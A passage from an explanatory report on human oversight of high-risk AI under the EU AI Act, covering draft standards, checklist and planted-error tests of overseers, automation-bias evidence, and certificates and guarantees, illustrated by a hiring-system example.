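The Omnibus also weakened a broader duty that has applied since February 2025. Article 4 originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but they need not guarantee any individual's level of literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller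 companies in particular.

The literacy duty covers staff who use any AI system, while Article 26(2) covers those who oversee high-risk ones. The weaker literacy duty removes a reason to test staff before the oversight rules apply, but it does not lower the standard of competence for overseers.

### Two standards in preparation

Technical standards could fill in some of what the Act leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard, one that the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

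The planned standard on human oversight, EN 18229-3, was a draft in the second half of 2026. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) dates the British draft to 30 July. The German draft followed on 7 August and was open for comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). An earlier plan covered human oversight, logging and transparency in a single standard.

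The draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector. DIN describes it as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it fits Article 14 better than Article 26(2). The employer, rather than the software company, usually chooses and trains the overseer. A standard for providers can therefore improve the screen the overseer uses without establishing whether the overseer is competent.

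The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to speed up their work on AI by skipping the final vote on a standard if the public consultation goes well, and dealing with the comments in the next version. If the draft EN 18229-3 takes this route, a proposal to add a test for overseers could not get into the first edition.

ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard meant to provide guidance on human oversight, was still a draft in early 2026. The consultation listed in DIN's *Information technology* (2025) closed on 16 February 2026.

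### A checklist and a test with planted errors

Regulators will need some way to tell whether oversight works. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare two methods. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to confirm that the employer has taken certain steps, such as training the overseer. In the second, an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while testers measure how many of its errors the overseers notice and correct.

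Suppose an employer uses an AI system to screen job applications, and Marta from the personnel department checks every rejection it recommends. An auditor goes through the file:

| Checklist item | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The employer has appointed an overseer | Letter of appointment | Pass |
| She knows about automation bias | Signed information sheet | Pass |
| She has had training | Record of a two-hour course | Pass |
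| She may override the system | Job description | Pass |
| She can stop the system | Button on her screen | Pass |

The employer then tests Marta on 200 invented applications that the system recommends rejecting. In 40 of them, the applicant is qualified and the system has made an error, such as misreading a foreign degree. The other 160 rejections are sound. Although Marta has passed every item on the checklist, she corrects only 12 of the 40 errors and wrongly overrides 8 of the 160 sound rejections. Her sensitivity is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%, and her specificity is 95%.

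In a year, the system recommends 5,000 rejections, 200 of them wrong. If Marta does as well as in the test, she will rescue 60 qualified applicants and miss 140. She will also override 240 correct rejections, so the total number of wrong decisions will rise from 200 to 380. Her review may still be worthwhile, because an unnecessary interview takes about an hour, while a wrongful rejection can keep somebody from getting a job. Her real results could be worse, since errors are one-fifth as common at work as in the test, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare.

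The test can also help explain her mistakes. The employer could give her similar applications without showing the system's recommendation. If she now recognises 32 of 40 qualified applicants, she probably trusts the system too much. If she recognises only 12, she may not know enough about foreign degrees, and a warning about automation bias won't help.

Langer and colleagues see serious practical problems with such tests. They need people who know how to run and interpret studies, the results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as the software and staff change. The employer can plant a misread degree, but can plant an unfair rejection only if people agree on what is unfair. Checklists are difficult too, because auditors could keep adding items about skills, working hours and training without ever completing the list.

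They suggest combining the two methods, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist is inconclusive. That rule would not have helped here, because Marta's checklist result is clear. It would be better to decide which overseers to test by how much harm their mistakes could do.

In a guide that is not legally binding, Spain's agency for supervising AI, AESIA (2025), recommends testing and training overseers with deliberate errors. The provider would build a "forced error" mode into the system to produce some wrong outputs, and the deployer would use it to test and train overseers. In one example, a system that controls an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error and enter the right dose.

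AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because one in a live system could cause harm. This restriction is sensible for systems involving insulin, but overseers may be more alert when they know they are being tested. For this reason, Texas mixes essays with known scores into its scorers' normal work. An employer could similarly mix invented job applicants with real ones, since wrongly rejecting an invented applicant would harm nobody.

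The guide also recommends an evaluation to check that people have absorbed their training. But its list of 32 suggested documents shows how easily a test can turn into paperwork. The list includes manuals that describe the forced-error function, but no record of how many errors the overseers caught.

### Evidence that assigned oversight can fail

Skilled people who check AI advice still follow some of it when it is wrong. In a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023), 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, both with and without AI help. Bauer (2026) reports in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help.

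This figure is a share of the clinicians' errors, not of all their diagnoses, and it does not show that AI made them worse. Suppose they would make 100 errors in 1,000 diagnoses on their own and 44 with AI, 20 of them because they followed wrong advice. Automation bias would then account for 45.5% of the errors made with AI, although AI had more than halved the total. The figure still matters for the AI Act because an overseer is supposed to catch errors of this kind.

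Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that an overseer's ability to override a system does not show in the system's output and declines when the system works well. The decline is plausible, because an overseer who rarely needs to step in gets little practice. Regulators can see that somebody was appointed and trained, but this is a poor guide to what that person can do. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, as Bauer describes them, address part of the problem by keeping a system in the high-risk class if the person added to oversee it cannot in fact overturn its output.

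Overseers can also fail because of how an organisation sets up their job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that some overseers are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do it. Marta's job description may allow her to override the system, but she would struggle to use that power if she had 20 seconds for each application or had to justify every override to an impatient manager. Testing her under realistic working conditions, rather than in a quiet room with plenty of time, would reveal these problems.

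### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green made a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argued that people generally cannot do what oversight policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore give governments false confidence in faulty algorithms and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start using it.

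If Green is right, Marta does harm even when she catches some errors. Her review may be the only reason the employer is willing to use a system that wrongly rejects 200 people a year. She misses 140 of these qualified people, who lose their chance, and the employer can blame her for it.

Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and risk management. Article 14 treats oversight as a safeguard against the risks that remain. If regulators enforce the other requirements, this weakens the criticism that oversight excuses bad systems.

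Gaube and colleagues think oversight can work under the right conditions. They accept that people miss errors and introduce new ones, and they cite Green for the point that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability. But they think organisations can improve it by giving overseers the knowledge, time, tools and authority they need, and by dividing the work. Marta would correct individual decisions, a technical team would look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer would enforce the rules. The technical team might notice that the system rejects most applicants with foreign degrees, which Marta could easily miss because she sees one application at a time.

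The evidence from breast screening partly supports both sides. Arbitrators in the London study dismissed most of the AI system's false alarms, but also most of its early warnings of cancer. Whether oversight works seems to depend on the task and the kind of error. This makes Green's claim about people's abilities too sweeping, but strengthens his case for demanding evidence first. Langer and colleagues' empirical tests could supply some of that evidence. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't explicitly require anyone to test whether they do.

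### Certificates and guarantees

An employer could also send Marta on a commercial course that ends in a certificate. The certificate may help to document her training, but Articles 14 and 26(2) do not mention one, and its value depends on what the course tests. A multiple-choice exam can show that she knows what automation bias is and what Article 14 requires, but not that she will notice a misread degree in her two-hundredth application of the day.

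The trained physicians in Pakistan still did much worse when some of the AI advice was wrong, and most people who took the half-day course in comparing faces wrongly believed it had helped them. High pass rates and satisfied graduates are therefore not evidence that a certificate works.

A certificate's seller could validate it by testing similar people with and without the course on the same planted errors. If certified overseers caught 60% of the errors and the others caught 40%, the certificate would be worth having, at least for that kind of system. If the others caught 58%, it would be of little use, however hard the exam. Because oversight depends so much on context, a certificate validated on medical scans would be weak evidence that someone can oversee a hiring system. Without such a study, an employer would do better to spend the money on testing its overseers with its own system.

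Bauer instead proposes a financial guarantee for companies that sell AI-produced work checked by humans. The seller would promise to pay the client if the work fails, which would be expensive for a seller with poor checkers. Suppose a job is worth €10,000 and the client can prove a failure only half the time. The promised payment must then be at least 10,000 / 0.5 = €20,000 to cover the client's loss on average. If the checkers rely on the same AI model that produced the work, they may repeat its mistakes, and failures become harder to prove. If the chance of proof falls to 40%, the payment must be at least €25,000.

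A guarantee has the advantage of depending on results, but the seller must be able to pay and a court must be willing to enforce it. A court that allows only compensation for the actual loss would cut either payment to €10,000. Bauer argues that courts could allow more to protect the client's interest in having people who can really step in, but knows of no court that has recognised that interest.
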